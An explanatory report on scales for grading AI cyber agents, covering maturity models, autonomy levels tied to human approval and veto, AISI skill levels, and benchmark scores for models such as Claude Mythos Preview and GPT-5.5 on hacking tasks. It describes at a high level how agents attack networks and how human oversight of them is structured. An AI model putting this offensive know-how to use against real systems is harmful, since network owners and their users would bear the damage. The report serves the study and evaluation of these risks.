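# Capability levels for AI cyber agents, from single tasks to planned campaigns

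## What is being graded, and what a maturity model claims

An AI cyber agent is an AI model with tools and software that let it act on computer systems over many steps. People build these agents to break into, test or defend networks, and much the same skills serve all three purposes. Governments, AI developers and security firms therefore want to know how capable an agent is, and several have drawn up scales that sort agents into levels. The lowest level is usually for agents that can carry out one well-defined task, and the highest is for agents that can plan and sustain a campaign, meaning several coordinated operations over weeks or longer.

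These scales are meant to help people predict what else an agent can do from what it has already done. Suppose an agent takes over a practice network of a dozen machines. The people who run a hospital's network want to know whether it could take over theirs, but nobody will test that on the real network. A level is supposed to let them infer the answer from the practice result.

### The agent

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US agency for civilian cyber defence (CISA), defines an agent system as typically consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The model, which is the part developers train, takes in text and produces text, but cannot act on a computer by itself. The scaffold sends the model a description of the goal,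 runs the command that the model writes, returns the output and repeats the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times. It may also keep notes for the model or give it a ready-made plan. The agencies also allow for systems with many sub-agents and software to coordinate them, so a scale that grades "the agent" may be grading several agents working together.

Capability, meaning what an agent can do when it tries and is well equipped, therefore belongs to the whole combination. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that tests of models in isolation understate the risk, and that model, harness (another word for scaffold), tools and autonomy should be assessed together. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has a reason to stress danger, but the point does not depend on its word. If a better scaffold lets the same model do more, a capability level for the model means little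 without a record of the scaffold, tools and autonomy it was tested with.

Autonomy, meaning how much an agent does and decides without a person, is an odd item in that sum because it depends partly on the agent's skill and partly on what its operator allows. For example, an agent that could run a whole intrusion alone may work for someone who approves every command. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five capability levels for AI agents in general, and grades inherent technical capability independently of what the agent is allowed to do.

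### The attack

Booz Allen divides a cyberattack into seven stages, which fall into four groups. The first is reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which machines face the internet and what software they run. The second is entry, in which the attacker gains initial access to one of those machines. The third is movement inside the network, in which the attacker collects passwords and other credentials, gains higher privileges and passes from machine to machine (lateral movement). In the fourth, the attacker achieves the objective, which may be to copy data, disrupt a service or control the system that administers everyone's accounts. An operation is a connected series of such steps against one target, in pursuit of one objective.

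A skill at one stage may not carry over to another, even if it has the same name. The security firm Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a list of skills the firm thinks testers should examine in AI models, separates a capability from the domain in which someone applies it. In reconnaissance, for example, an attacker who starts from outside works from public sources, while an attacker with a foothold works from captured traffic and configuration files and has to decide what is worth collecting. Irregular also lists staying hidden as a separate skill, which matters at every stage and which a test without defenders will not measure.

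Entry often depends on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it. A one-day is already public, and attackers rely on owners who have not yet repaired it. Irregular distinguishes between finding new flaws, writing working exploits for given flaws, and recognising which systems have a known flaw. Official testers make a similar distinction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes for AI testing, reports results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability", so a high score does not show whether the model would have found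 the flaw.

Most of the evidence in this field comes from two kinds of test, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, the designers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a security weakness. Whoever produces the string has solved the task, so scoring is easy and rarely disputed. Most such tasks involve one or a few weaknesses on a small system. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks and defences, and it can hold a whole operation from first foothold to objective. In both kinds of test, the designers normally build in a path to success (a planted route), so the agent is searching for something that certainly exists, while a real attacker can't be sure there is a path to find.

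Irregular leaves reasoning, planning and orchestration out of its list because they are not unique to cybersecurity, although it says they commonly hold AI systems back. Leaving them out is sensible for a list of cyber skills, but a scale that ends in campaigns has to include them, because planning would account for most of the difference between its top and middle levels.

### The original maturity model

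Grading capability in levels of "maturity" comes from software project management. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, began work on a method for the federal government to assess its software contractors. Projects often ran very late and cost twice the planned budget. The result was the Capability Maturity Model. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) is the standard account of it.

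The model grades an organisation's processes for planning, checking and correcting its work. At Level 1 (Initial) people improvise, and success depends on who is on the team. At Level 2 (Repeatable) managers track cost and schedule well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project. At Level 3 (Defined) the organisation has one documented process, which each project adapts. At Level 4 (Managed) it measures its process and its products and keeps both within numerical limits. At Level 5 (Optimizing) it uses those measurements to keep improving the process.

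Paulk and colleagues distinguish process capability, the range of results to expect from a process, from process performance, the results a project actually achieved. A team that has to learn an unfamiliar technology, for example, may perform below its organisation's capability. The distinction applies almost unchanged to AI agents, since a test records an agent's performance while a level is a claim about its capability.

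A maturity level predicts a spread of outcomes across projects, so a single good result is weak evidence of an organisation's level. Paulk and colleagues imagine ten projects of the same size, all due on 1 May. As the organisation matures, the average delivery date moves closer to 1 May, the dates cluster more tightly around it, and development takes less time. Even chaotic organisations sometimes produce excellent software, through what Paulk and colleagues call "the heroic efforts of a dedicated team". An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts is hard to grade for the same reason.

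### Three claims

Anyone who puts an organisation or an agent on a scale of this kind makes three claims about the levels.

The levels are ordered, with Level 3 above Level 2. Paulk and colleagues call theirs an "ordinal scale", which ranks levels without measuring the distance between them. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 need not equal the step from Level 4 to Level 5, so it makes no sense to average an agent's levels or to say that Level 4 is twice Level 2.

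The levels are also cumulative, meaning that an agent at any level meets the requirements of all the lower ones. Most of the maturity model's predictive value comes from this claim. If it is true, an assessor who sees one convincing success at Level 4 can, without further tests, expect the agent to succeed at Levels 1 to 3, and one who sees a convincing failure at Level 2 can rule out every higher level. Otherwise, a level shows little more than that the agent passed a particular test.

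Lastly, each level is recognisable from evidence, so that two competent assessors with the same facts would give the same grade.

For organisations, Paulk and colleagues defend the cumulative claim by explaining why the higher levels need the lower ones. A firm that measures everything (Level 4) before its projects share a process (Level 3) gets numbers that mean something different on each project. One that tries to optimise (Level 5) before it has reduced random variation (Level 4) cannot tell whether a change helped. They concede that a Level 1 organisation can benefit from higher-level practices, such as peer review, but argue that without a foundation these practices fail "at the very point they are needed most – under stress". The cumulative claim is therefore weaker than it first sounds, since a low-level organisation may use high-level practices but cannot be relied on to keep using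 them. An AI agent has no management structure to provide a similar reason, so whether its skills build on one another has to be tested.

The Capability Maturity Model makes its levels recognisable by giving each one above the first a list of "key process areas", with goals for each area. Level 2 has six areas, including requirements management and project planning. An organisation reaches the level only when it satisfies every goal in every area. Even this strict rule left two difficulties that anyone designing a scale for agents should expect.

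One difficulty concerned the questionnaire that the institute released in 1987 as a simple aid to assessment. Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often mistook it for the model itself. People can easily make the same mistake with a benchmark score, because it is more concrete than the level it is meant to indicate. The other difficulty was that so few organisations had reached Levels 4 and 5 by 1993 that the institute described those levels partly by analogy with other industries. Designers can define a level before anyone has seen an example of it, but its description is a conjecture until examples appear.

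### Grading the organisation or grading the agent

Most documents with a title like "AI maturity model for cybersecurity" grade an organisation, as the original maturity model did. They rate how well a company or public agency has adopted AI, whereas the scales in this report rate what the AI can do.

*Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* (Iddya, 2026), from the security vendor Darktrace, presents a typical organisational maturity model. It describes five levels for a company's security team, from L0, where people do most of the work by hand, to L4, where AI systems perform most tasks and people keep high-level oversight. Iddya is a marketing director at Darktrace, and the levels draw on the firm's experience with customers of its products, so the approving tone about the higher levels is to be expected.

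By contrast, Khurana and Jain (2025) grade the agent in *SoK*. They score it from 1 to 5 on each of several security functions, and separately on general abilities such as planning and memory, which they call "agentic capability maturity". The table lists their exploitation levels beside Iddya's, matched only by rank.

| Rank | The security team (Iddya) | The agent's exploitation skill (Khurana and Jain) |
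|---|---|---|
| Lowest | L0: people work mostly by hand | 1: notes a plausible vulnerability |
| Second | L1: people use automation rules wherever possible | 2: triggers the vulnerability harmlessly to confirm it |
| Third | L2: AI assists with research, under close checking | 3: achieves a limited, local effect |
| Fourth | L3: people trust specialised AI agents with specific tasks and decisions | 4: gains broad control of an application's core functions or data |
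| Highest | L4: AI agents do most tasks, with high-level human oversight | 5: breaks out of the application and controls the system beneath it |

Two banks that buy the same defensive agent can get different ratings on Iddya's scale. A bank that has the agent summarise alerts for an analyst to check sits around L2, while one that lets it investigate and cut off infected machines on its own sits nearer L4. A bank's rating also gives no information about an agent that an attacker might use against it.

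The name "maturity model" is a poor guide to what is being graded, even in work about agents. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, offers a "preliminary capability maturity model" with steps from assisted to fully autonomous operation, meant to help organisations adopt AI gradually. The US government's "AI Capability Maturity Model", in GSA's *AI Guide for Government*, also concerns organisations, since it grades federal agencies.

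Khurana and Jain also ran a small test of whether assessors can recognise levels. They applied their scheme to 21 published works. In a pilot on ten papers, two researchers graded independently, and their agreement was 0.73 on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.82 after they discussed their differences and revised the instructions. Both figures are respectable, though Khurana and Jain call them provisional. They also measure agreement about descriptions of agents in papers, which is easier to reach than agreement about what a running agent can do.

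### No agreed standard

No scale for cyber agents has the standing that the Capability Maturity Model once had for software contractors. The US government has moved towards one, mostly out of public view. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations and for deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". That process is classified, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also called for a voluntary framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in August the White House had finalised a framework for testing frontier models but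 had not yet published it.

The public scales fall into four kinds. Scales of autonomy grade how much the agent does and decides on its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for example, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. Scales of skill grade the difficulty of the tasks the agent can complete, from a beginner's exercise to work that takes an expert. A third kind grades the agent by which human attackers' operations it could match, from those of lone amateurs to those of the services of powerful states. Risk thresholds mark when an AI developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards before release.

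An agent can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. For example, a clumsy agent left running unattended for a week has a lot of autonomy but very little skill.

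## Levels of autonomy, or who makes the decisions

Buyers will probably assume that an autonomous hacking agent is also clever, and vendors have little reason to correct them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist at the Spanish firm Alias Robotics, wrote *Cybersecurity AI* in June 2025 to correct that impression. He thought that vendors were selling automated tools as autonomous ones, and that customers who believed them would stop checking the tools' work just when it most needed checking. He proposed six levels of autonomy, adapted from the levels of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International publishes.

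### Six levels borrowed from driving

At Level 0 a security professional works with no tools, which Mayoral-Vilches considers impossible in practice, since even a terminal is a tool. At Level 1 tools carry out commands but never suggest the next one. At Level 2 a language model suggests a strategy and writes code, but a person carries out every action. A Level 3 system runs complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios, but needs a person to handle unusual cases and check its results. A Level 4 system is meant to handle a whole security assessment with minimal human intervention. A Level 5 system handles every task in all conditions without people, like a car with no steering wheel. In June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches judged that no Level 5 system existed and that perhaps none ever would.

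For each level, he also marks which of four activities a system performs by itself: planning how to test or secure a target, scanning it for vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and mitigating them.

| Level | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No tools | No | No | No | No | Impossible in practice |
| 1: Manual | No | No | No | No | Metasploit |
| 2: Assisted by a language model | Yes | No | No | No | PentestGPT |
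| 3: Semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4: Cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAI |
| 5: Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None (aspirational) |

Systems take over planning first, at Level 2, and keep it at every higher level. The planning column therefore can't distinguish an agent that picks the next command from one that organises a campaign. Levels 4 and 5 have identical rows and differ only in the range of conditions the system can handle and whether people oversee it. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in mitigation, which an attacker doesn't want to do. Going by the table alone, an attacking agent could keep improving and never leave Level 3. The scale suits the commercial security-testing tools that Mayoral-Vilches had in mind better than it suits an attacker's agent.

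*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) restates the levels and says more about strategy. At Level 3 a person still has to step in for strategic decisions, and at Level 4 the system makes tactical decisions while people give strategic guidance. The "planning" that begins at Level 2 must therefore be less than strategy, probably a list of steps towards an objective that a person has already chosen. Level 2 is unclear in this version because the system only plans in the table, while the written description has it scanning for vulnerabilities under supervision and doesn't mention planning.

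Adaptations of the SAE driving levels differ on when a Level 4 system needs human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes another adaptation, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which a Level 4 agent does everything by itself in certain circumstances and a person oversees it when those circumstances no longer hold. Mayoral-Vilches's Level 4 systems "still require human oversight" even in the settings they suit. One of them is CAI, his own firm's product, which he elsewhere calls "semi-autonomous" in practice.

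### Automation, autonomy and the veto

Mayoral-Vilches bases the scale on a distinction from robotics. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system adapts its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers didn't explicitly program it for. An old-fashioned web scanner is automated because it crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known pattern. An AI agent can decide which parts of the site look promising, write an exploit for what it finds there and interpret the result. The test is whether the system adapts intelligently, so a scanner that can handle a very complicated site is still only automated.

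He also rules out Level 5 for any system whose work a person can veto, even if the person reviews it hours later, because the veto makes that person part of the decision-making. If a person has to click before the system can continue, he allows Level 3 at most.

Mayoral-Vilches's distinction between automated and autonomous systems depends on adaptation, while the rule for the top level depends on human supervision. The welding robot runs without supervision, but by his definition it is only automated. An agent that invents a new way into a network and then waits for a reviewer has adapted, but the rule still keeps it off the top level. A single scale has to combine the two, and Mayoral-Vilches does not explain how much adaptation offsets a given amount of supervision.

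The veto rule is also very strict. Read literally, it would exclude any agent whose operator can switch it off. Lassiter and Bent report a scheme with three levels from the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries. It distinguishes systems that act only after a person approves, systems that act unless a person steps in, and systems that act with no human involvement. The difference matters a great deal in an attack, because an operator who must approve each command slows the agent to human speed, while one who could in theory interrupt it may not learn what it did until the next morning.

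### Strategy as the user's part

Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, had already used the word autonomy in a quite different sense. Ko, a security researcher at the University of Queensland, writes about defence, and his main concern is speed. In 2018 organisations took an average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system, and an attacker may need less time to write an exploit. Ko argues that only automatic detection and repair could close this gap, and he describes four phases towards "full cyber autonomy".

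In Phase 1 (data fusion), tools combine records from many machines so users can see what is happening on their networks. In Phase 2 (workflow automation), tools respond to simple situations by following fixed if-then rules. Security teams call a set of these rules a playbook. In Phase 3 (operation), tools find problems in real time and take account of context, including changes in the organisation's structure and policies. In Phase 4, which Ko calls strategic, a user states a strategy in plain language and the system works out how to carry it out.

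A hospital manager, for example, might tell a Phase 4 system to keep patient records available all weekend, even if billing has to go offline. The system would have to work out which machines the records depend on, what to watch and when to take billing offline. Ko expects this to require artificial general intelligence, because the system must understand what a speaker means in context and respect ethical and legal norms that vary between countries. The manager has still chosen the objective and ranked it above billing.

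So "strategic" describes the kind of instruction the system can accept. Ko says that autonomy "is not full automation" and compares it to a symbiosis, in which the person contributes strategy and the software contributes scale and speed. The user is the one who becomes autonomous, since a person with no technical background no longer depends on experts. The top level of Ko's scale therefore still has a person giving orders, unlike the top level of Mayoral-Vilches's, which involves no person.

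Ko notes that attackers could use the same capabilities. An offensive agent at Phase 4 would accept an order such as "find out what this company will bid for the contract" and choose the targets, timing and methods itself. Those choices are most of what planning a campaign involves, although someone else would have set the aim.

### XBOW and its reviewers

The start-up XBOW makes an AI agent of the same name that looks for vulnerabilities in web applications. In June 2025 the agent reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. XBOW (2025) reported in August that the agent had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. *The Road to Top 1*, the company's account of the US result, describes the agent as "fully autonomous" and says that it "requires no human input". It also says that the company's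 security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

The review is a veto point, so under Mayoral-Vilches's rule XBOW cannot be at Level 5, and he puts it at Level 3 or 4. He thinks the agent needed the review because someone had to filter out its mistakes before the reports were sent. XBOW presents the review as a formality. If it was, HackerOne could have raised the agent's level by changing a policy, without any change to the software.

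XBOW does not give the number of reports that the reviewers stopped, which would help to settle the matter. Of the nearly 1,060 reports that the company submitted, recipients had fixed the flaws in 130 and acknowledged another 303 by the time of its account. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were merely informative and 36 were not applicable, most of which XBOW's own staff had closed. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Oege de Moor, the company's founder, puts the agent's rate of false alarms at between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw. The reviewers therefore probably had some mistakes to catch, but this is far from showing that the agent could not have managed without them.

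The human decisions made before the agent started matter more than the review when judging its planning. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets. XBOW's staff used language models and some manual work to interpret each company's rules. They made at least one mistake, and a company that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW from its programme. The staff then built a scoring system that ranked targets by signals such as the software in use, the protections in place and login forms. De Moor told CyberScoop that "you need to decide what you point it at". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, described the agent's workflow as "autonomous within the scope you set for it".

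People, and software they had designed for the purpose, decided which targets to pursue, while the agent decided how to break into each one. An attacker planning a campaign would have to make both kinds of decision.

### Machines alone in a closed game

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition between autonomous systems. According to Ko, the finalists' systems found software vulnerabilities, proved they were real and repaired them in real time, without human intervention. They also attacked the other finalists' machines.

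Level 4 is the highest grade these systems could reasonably receive. The veto rule doesn't exclude them from Level 5, and they scanned, exploited and mitigated, which is more than the table requires for Level 3. But a Level 5 system must perform every task in all conditions, and these systems did their work inside one closed game, where the organisers had decided who the opponents were and what counted as winning.

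It is less clear whether they count as autonomous in the sense of adapting to situations nobody had programmed them for. Their designers had not told them where the flaws were, but had chosen the search methods, such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Careful assessors could disagree, because Mayoral-Vilches does not specify how far a situation must depart from what the designers expected.

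Ko treats the contest as proof that cyber autonomy is feasible, but he discusses it under Phase 2, two phases below the one he calls strategic. On his scale, operating without people is not enough to place a system near the top.

### Permission and ability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. An agent that has to ask permission at every step would therefore get a low level, however capable it is.

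The five levels, from least to most autonomous, correspond to the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's skill, the paper describes an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and gets the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The operator plans the work and asks the agent for help with searches and summaries. The approver supplies passwords and signs off important actions. The observer can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

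Requiring a user's approval may do little to make cyber agents less dangerous. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that can do so once its user gives a simple approval, and conclude that the two carry similar risks. Similarly, if a criminal clicks "approve" two hundred times during an intrusion without reading the requests, the approvals only slow it down. A safety rule that covered only agents at the highest level of autonomy would not apply to that criminal's agent.

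In July 2026 Haining Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil paired five capability levels (C1 to C5) with five permission levels (A1 to A5) in *Separating Capability from Permission*. An agent's capability level limits its permission level, so a C4 agent may work at A4 or below, and the owner chooses the permission level according to the risk. One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 but run it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Without reassessing its capability, they could lower it to A2, where it would only recommend repairs.

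The ceiling is a rule for responsible owners, and an attacker may ignore it. Someone with little to lose can run a mediocre agent against a thousand networks and hope that a few attempts succeed. A high level of permission in real-world use therefore reflects the operator's tolerance for risk more than the agent's ability.

Separating the scales also leaves open what counts as planning. Zheng and colleagues reserve C4 for agents that can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. The drilling-data system is graded C4 because a supervising agent takes a request to "find and fix data gaps" and passes it to specialised agents that detect the gap, diagnose the cause and run the repair. This plan is modest, since the designers had already supplied the specialists, which typically reason in three or four steps, and the work could be done in few other orders.

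### What unsupervised success shows

Autonomy is still relevant to capability. If an agent succeeds with nobody there to help, we can rule out human help, one of the main alternative explanations for its success.

Supervision can make an agent's success much weaker evidence of its ability. Suppose an operation has 20 steps and any uncorrected mistake is fatal. A strong agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and a weak one 80 per cent. Working alone, the strong agent succeeds in about 36 per cent of attempts (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times) and the weak one in about 1 per cent, which makes the strong agent about 31 times as likely to succeed. With a supervisor who corrects nine mistakes in ten, the success rates rise to about 90 and 67 per cent, and the strong agent is only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Real steps are not independent and real mistakes are often recoverable,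 but supervision still makes it harder to tell good agents from bad ones.

Feng and colleagues use the same reasoning in their proposed test of autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at the highest level. Otherwise, a standby user helps a little more each round, first by approving actions, then by giving advice and so on, until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed to get there.

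This is a sensible test, but it measures what the agent needs, while their definition concerns what its designers chose. An agent that stalls in the first round may lack the skill to continue, or it may be waiting for approval as its designers instructed. The result is the same either way, and one would have to read the logs or the instructions to know which happened. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so this confusion is probably common.

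An assessor should raise their estimate of an agent's capability when the agent succeeds unsupervised, but should not lower it when the agent has to ask permission, since a cautious employer or a platform's policy may impose that requirement.

Unsupervised success is weaker evidence of planning when people made more of the decisions before the agent started. A computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread through thousands of networks without human help by following a routine that its author wrote. XBOW's makers built the ranking that supplied its targets, and the organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge set the objective for the competing machines. An autonomy level limits how much of the plan a person could have supplied during the run. It does not measure how much a person or the scaffold supplied beforehand, or how difficult the agent's remaining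 choices were. To judge those, an assessor has to know what alternatives the agent had and what it did when one of them failed.

An autonomy scale can rank a better planner below a worse one. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, an agent that designed an excellent six-month campaign but left people to type the commands would be at Level 2, while a tool that broke into one badly protected website by itself would be at Level 3.

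## Levels of skill, from beginner tasks to expert tasks

A skill scale rates what an agent can do, regardless of who approved its commands. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. It sorts its collection of nearly a hundred self-contained hacking problems into four levels.

### Four levels of task

AISI assigns each task to a level by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. The glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the people at each level. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or an engineer, is comfortable with computers but knows little or nothing about security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and AISI also places opportunistic criminals and less skilled hackers for hire at this level. A practitioner has three to ten years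 of experience, or specialises in one part of the field, as ransomware developers do. An expert has at least ten years of experience and deep knowledge of several areas of both attack and defence.

Levels describe tasks, so an agent gets a success rate at each of the four levels and no overall grade. Anyone who wants to call a model "expert-level" has to decide what success rate is enough, and the choice matters a great deal. AISI's list of milestones marks the first successes at each level, which come long before reliable ones. It shows models moving from apprentice tasks in 2023 to expert tasks in 2025, but in late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9 per cent of the time.

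The years of experience are only a rough guide to difficulty. The same list of milestones puts apprentice tasks at less than a year of experience, while the glossary puts them at one to three years. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the first expert task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", while AISI gives more than ten.

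The skill levels also describe a person working without an AI agent, so an "expert" task is one that used to need an expert. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes research in which people attempted capture-the-flag tasks using chatbots that ran the best models of August 2025. Even with eight hours, novices and technically trained users found the harder tasks very difficult. RAND now finds that people with no security expertise can solve all of them by using an agent.

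### The scores so far

By the time of the *Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models succeeded at apprentice tasks about half the time. No model completed any expert task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its charts for the two lower levels go back to 2022. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) at the two lower levels and 50 million at the two upper levels.

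Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, raised the expert score to 73 per cent. The table gives its results at all four levels. The figures for the other three levels are approximate and come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

| Level of task | Human experience | Mythos Preview's success rate | Token limit per attempt |
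|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none in security | About 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | About 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | About 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 73% | 50 million |

When the token limit is the same, scores are higher on the easier level. Mythos Preview seems to do better at practitioner tasks than at apprentice tasks, but it had twenty times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks.

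OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it scored 99 per cent at practitioner level and 71.4 per cent at expert level. The article does not give a token limit, though AISI had allowed Mythos Preview 50 million tokens at these levels. It puts Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent on expert tasks, without explaining the change from 73, and two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, at 52.4 and 48.6 per cent. These four expert scores would all fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three more attempts out of 105 than Mythos Preview. AISI treats the gap as within the margin of error.

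Two models with similar scores near the top of a test can also differ substantially in skill. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both near the maximum score on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them. Epoch AI considers the April version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

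AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, used the four levels again to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading companies' closed models. The comparison used 70 AISI tasks: 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well at every level as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone with suitable computers could therefore run a model with these skills about four months after the skills first appeared in closed models.

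On another set of tasks, models did not always score lower at harder levels. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, agents attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular sorts the 226 challenges by predicted difficulty into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation that Irregular carried out with OpenAI, OpenAI's new flagship model solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent, so its score rose slightly with predicted difficulty. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

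Going by these results, the levels do not seem to be cumulative, because an assessor could not safely assume that a model that succeeds at Hard challenges would also succeed at Medium ones. One reason may be that nobody knows in advance whether a real product has a flaw within reach, so some "Medium" targets may be close to impossible. A model's strengths also differ from a person's. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

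### The time horizon

AISI's levels only rank tasks, just as the original maturity model only ranked organisations. METR, a research non-profit, instead uses a continuous measure called the time horizon, which is based on how long a skilled person would need to work on a task.

To estimate a model's horizon, AISI gives every task a duration. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all of them and works out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simple curve for this purpose is

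p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of b.

For example, a hypothetical model might have a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours and succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. For p(1) to equal 0.8, (1/8)^b must equal 1/4, so b is 2/3. For a 20-hour task, (20/8)^(2/3) is about 1.84, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + 1.84), or about 35 per cent.

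This model's horizon is 8 hours at 50 per cent reliability but 1 hour at 80 per cent, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. The prediction for long tasks also depends heavily on b. If b were 2 and the 50 per cent horizon were still 8 hours, the chance of success on a 20-hour task would be about 14 per cent.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

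### Doubling times, and the end of the ruler

According to the *Trends Report*, the 50 per cent horizon for cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80 per cent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one. The newer estimate comes from only a few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out.

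Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI is unsure whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tasks can hardly settle the question, because the best models now rarely fail them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. To fit the curve, AISI needs to see where a model begins to fail. If a model never fails, a horizon of 30 hours fits the results about as well as one of 300 hours, and the results can't determine b. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

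Professional work often takes much longer than 12 hours. Most penetration tests, in which a client pays specialists to break into its systems, last one to two weeks, according to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). At 40 hours a week, that is roughly three to seven times as long as AISI's longest task.

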